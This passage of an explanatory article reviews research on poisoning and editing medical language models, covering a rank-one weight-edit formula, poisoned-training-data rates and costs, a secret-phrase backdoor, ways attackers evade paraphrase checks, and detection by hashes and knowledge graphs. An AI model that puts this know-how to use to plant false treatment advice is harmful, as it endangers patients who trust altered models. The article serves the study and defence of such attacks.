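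W′ = W + (v′ − W × k) × kᵀ / (kᵀ × k)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row. The added part is a low-rank adapter of rank 1, which the attacker calculates from a formula instead of training it on many examples.

One of the test sentences says that insulin is a common medication and leaves the model to complete what it treats. The right answer is high blood sugar. Suppose that the value consists of just three scores, one for each possible completion:

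| Key | High blood sugar | Low blood sugar | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, before the edit | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Insulin, after the edit | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Aspirin, before and after | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At a temperature of 1, the probability of "low blood sugar" rises from 1.8% to 97.6%. The scores for aspirin stay the same because its key doesn't overlap with insulin's in this example. A differently worded question about insulin produces a similar key, so it gets mostly the new scores.

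Suppose the invented hospital downloads the edited model from a public website. The model still describes aspirin correctly and writes good summaries, but it advises insulin for a patient whose blood sugar is already dangerously low. An experienced nurse would notice the error, but a worried relative at home might not. Other errors are harder to spot, such as a doubled daily limit for paracetamol. Han and colleagues give this example and say it could cause liver damage.

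The researchers tested 1,025 false medical statements. On average, editing the models made the correct completion less likely and the false one much more likely, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. The edits also affected longer answers. After the researchers taught one model that nitroprusside, a blood pressure drug, treats high blood sugar, it repeated the claim in other contexts.

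In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) had already edited BioGPT, a small biomedical model, to recommend mesna instead of Tylenol for pain in breast cancer patients. The edited models sometimes wrote incoherent text, while fine-tuned models gave better-written false answers.

### False articles in the original training data

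An attacker can plant false text in a model's original training data without having access to the model. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used, and compared models trained on altered copies with models trained on the unaltered version.

According to TechSpot, researchers chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles about them. They began by replacing 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text, then tried smaller amounts. A model was still more likely to repeat medical errors when false text made up 0.001% of all its training tokens.

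Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers were wrong at this level of poisoning. The increase is the better measure of the poisoning's effect, because a model trained on clean data also makes medical mistakes.

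The researchers estimated that poisoning the same share of a larger model's 2 trillion training tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That assumes the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents worked on all of them, although the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

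Those documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a secret phrase. False medical facts may be harder to plant because the rest of the training data contradicts them, whereas nothing contradicts a made-up phrase. So 250 documents may be far too few to make a large model produce claims that vaccines are dangerous.

A real attacker must also get the text into the data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing so through comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of pages, 71.9% of simulated comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use. The chance that a given page carries the attacker's comment into the training data is therefore

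0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages has to try about 190,000. That is feasible with software that posts comments automatically, but moderators might delete many of the comments.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Pfizer over Moderna. The models came to favour that company too, but later training on ordinary conversations weakened the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This is some reason to doubt that planted comments would have much influence on a large commercial chatbot. However, TechSpot reports that later training failed to repair the damage in the Pile experiment. The two experiments used different false text and measured different things, so neither shows how much of the effect would remain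 in today's largest models.

### Why standard medical tests miss the change

Alber and colleagues' poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on five standard medical tests. Such tests ask about hundreds of different facts, and an attacker needs to change only a few. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, that the hospital's model normally answers 800 correctly, and that one of those depends on the edited fact about insulin. The score falls from 80.0% to 79.9%. Its standard error, the typical error due to the choice of questions, is

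√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

so nobody could notice the difference.

Yang and colleagues altered much more than one fact in their models, yet most of the models' test scores barely changed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the version of GPT-4o that recommended dangerous drugs scored 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for the version trained on normal prescriptions. But on MedMCQA, another test, the version that advised against vaccines scored 69.9%, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart, a larger gap than chance would easily explain. A hospital that receives only the altered model would have no clean counterpart to compare it with.

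The evidence from weight editing is narrower. Han and colleagues found no change in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. This shows that the edited model still wrote normally, but not that it would have passed a medical exam. When they planted 1,048 false statements matched to questions from a medical licensing exam, Llama-3 8B changed its answer to 36.0% of the questions, so a test can detect an altered fact if it covers that fact.

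A lower score on a general test doesn't prove sabotage either. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on false statements about capital cities or about the spleen, and other copies on the corresponding true statements. Training on the spleen statements lowered the score on a general test of 14,042 questions by 8 points, but the copy trained on false statements scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained on true ones. An auditor could tell from the drop that someone had retrained the model, but not whether they had taught it anything false.

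Even asking a model directly about an altered fact may not reveal the change. In another experiment, the researchers had small models answer yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed program used the answers to pick a city. With one model, 63 picks changed from the true capital to the planted one, and for 26 of those countries the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. A model might likewise state correctly what insulin treats and still recommend it to the wrong patient, although nobody has shown this for medical facts.

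With more false statements, the eight models tested preferred the planted capital in over 95% of direct questions, but its share of the picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. High success rates on direct questions may therefore overstate how often an edited fact would change a treatment.

### Checking the weights

The hospital could check the file's hash before using it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code. If the original developer publishes the hash, anyone can detect an edited copy by comparing the two codes. Han and colleagues recommend this, along with a permanent record of every later change, but did not test it on a large scale.

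A hash shows only whether a model file differs from the original. The hash will change for a legitimate reason if a supplier has fine-tuned the model on local forms and abbreviations. It will still match if the developer trained the original on poisoned text.

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of bad training in the weights. In the adapters for Llama-3.3 70B, the largest values tended to be bigger when the training data contained more bad answers. The researchers tried to reverse the attack by shrinking those values. Unnecessary X-ray recommendations fell from 100% to 72%, but other kinds of bad advice were harder to reduce. The method also needs a normal adapter for comparison, which a hospital may not have.

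### Checking the answers

Rewording the question is another way to look for tampering, since an altered model may depend on the exact wording used in its training. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts, the success rate of the fine-tuning attack fell by 43 percentage points on average for GPT-4o and by 17 for Llama-3.3 70B. An attacker can prepare for this by including paraphrased prompts in the training data, which reduced the drop to 10 points for GPT-4o and eliminated it for Llama.

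Another model, GPT-4, was less than 1% accurate at telling malicious answers from clean ones. That is far worse than guessing, so it probably accepted nearly all the malicious ones.

Alber and colleagues had more success with a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the known relationships between them. Their software finds the medical claims in an answer and looks each one up. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) explains that the software marks a claim as possible misinformation if the graph doesn't confirm it. The graph would link insulin to high blood sugar, so the software should flag the hospital model's false claim, however the attacker planted it.

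In a test on 1,000 passages, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The researchers also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful passages caught, R, with the share of flags that are correct, P:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 80%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. If half of the test passages were harmful, the software wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if only one answer in 100 were harmful, about 96% of the flags would be false alarms. False claims would be rarer in everyday use than in the test, so most flags would probably be false alarms, as with the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

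The graph also can't catch bad advice that contains no false relationship. An MRI scan can help diagnose many conditions, so a model that orders one for every patient may pass the check. Good advice about a new treatment may fail it, because the graph may not include the treatment yet.

### From the laboratory to the public

For most people who want to spread false health information, standing instructions are the easiest of the four methods because they require only an account and a few sentences. Fine-tuning and weight editing take some technical knowledge, and the attacker must then persuade people to use the altered copy. Poisoning the original training data could reach the most people, but the attacker can't know which pages a developer will collect or what the finished model will learn from them.

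Some evidence of altered chatbots comes from outside the laboratory. Modi and colleagues built a disinformation chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers can share their own versions of ChatGPT. They also found public tools there that were already producing health disinformation, according to the University of South Australia (2025). This does not show how many people used the tools, whether their makers meant to deceive anyone, or whether any patients were harmed.

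The store's owner could easily catch most of the crude examples by asking each new chatbot a few questions with well-known answers. Four of the five chatbots in Modi and colleagues' study gave a false answer to every question. A chatbot instructed to lie about only one drug would probably pass this test. Yang and colleagues recommend showing users the complete prompt, which would reveal hidden instructions but not a change in the model's weights.

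False information planted online has also reached public chatbots. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some scientists cited the preprints, although one preprint included a statement that the entire paper was made up.

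This was a test rather than a hostile campaign, and it may not have involved poisoned training data, since a chatbot that searches the web can find a new page without retraining. The invented disease also had no accurate articles competing with it, whereas a false claim about a well-known vaccine would compete with many.

None of the four main studies measured whether patients believe an altered model, but there are reasons to expect that some would. Modi and colleagues cite a poll in which nearly one adult in six used chatbots for health information. A review, *Generative AI and health misinformation*, notes that models often support false claims with causal explanations and scientific language, which make misinformation more plausible and easier to remember. In the intensive care experiment, even physicians often followed a misleading model, but they were making quick decisions about invented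 cases, whereas a patient alarmed by a chatbot's answer can still ask a doctor.

The four studies also document no case of a hostile group altering a medical model and injuring patients with it. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because harm from an altered model would be as hard to recognise as harm from a prompt injection.
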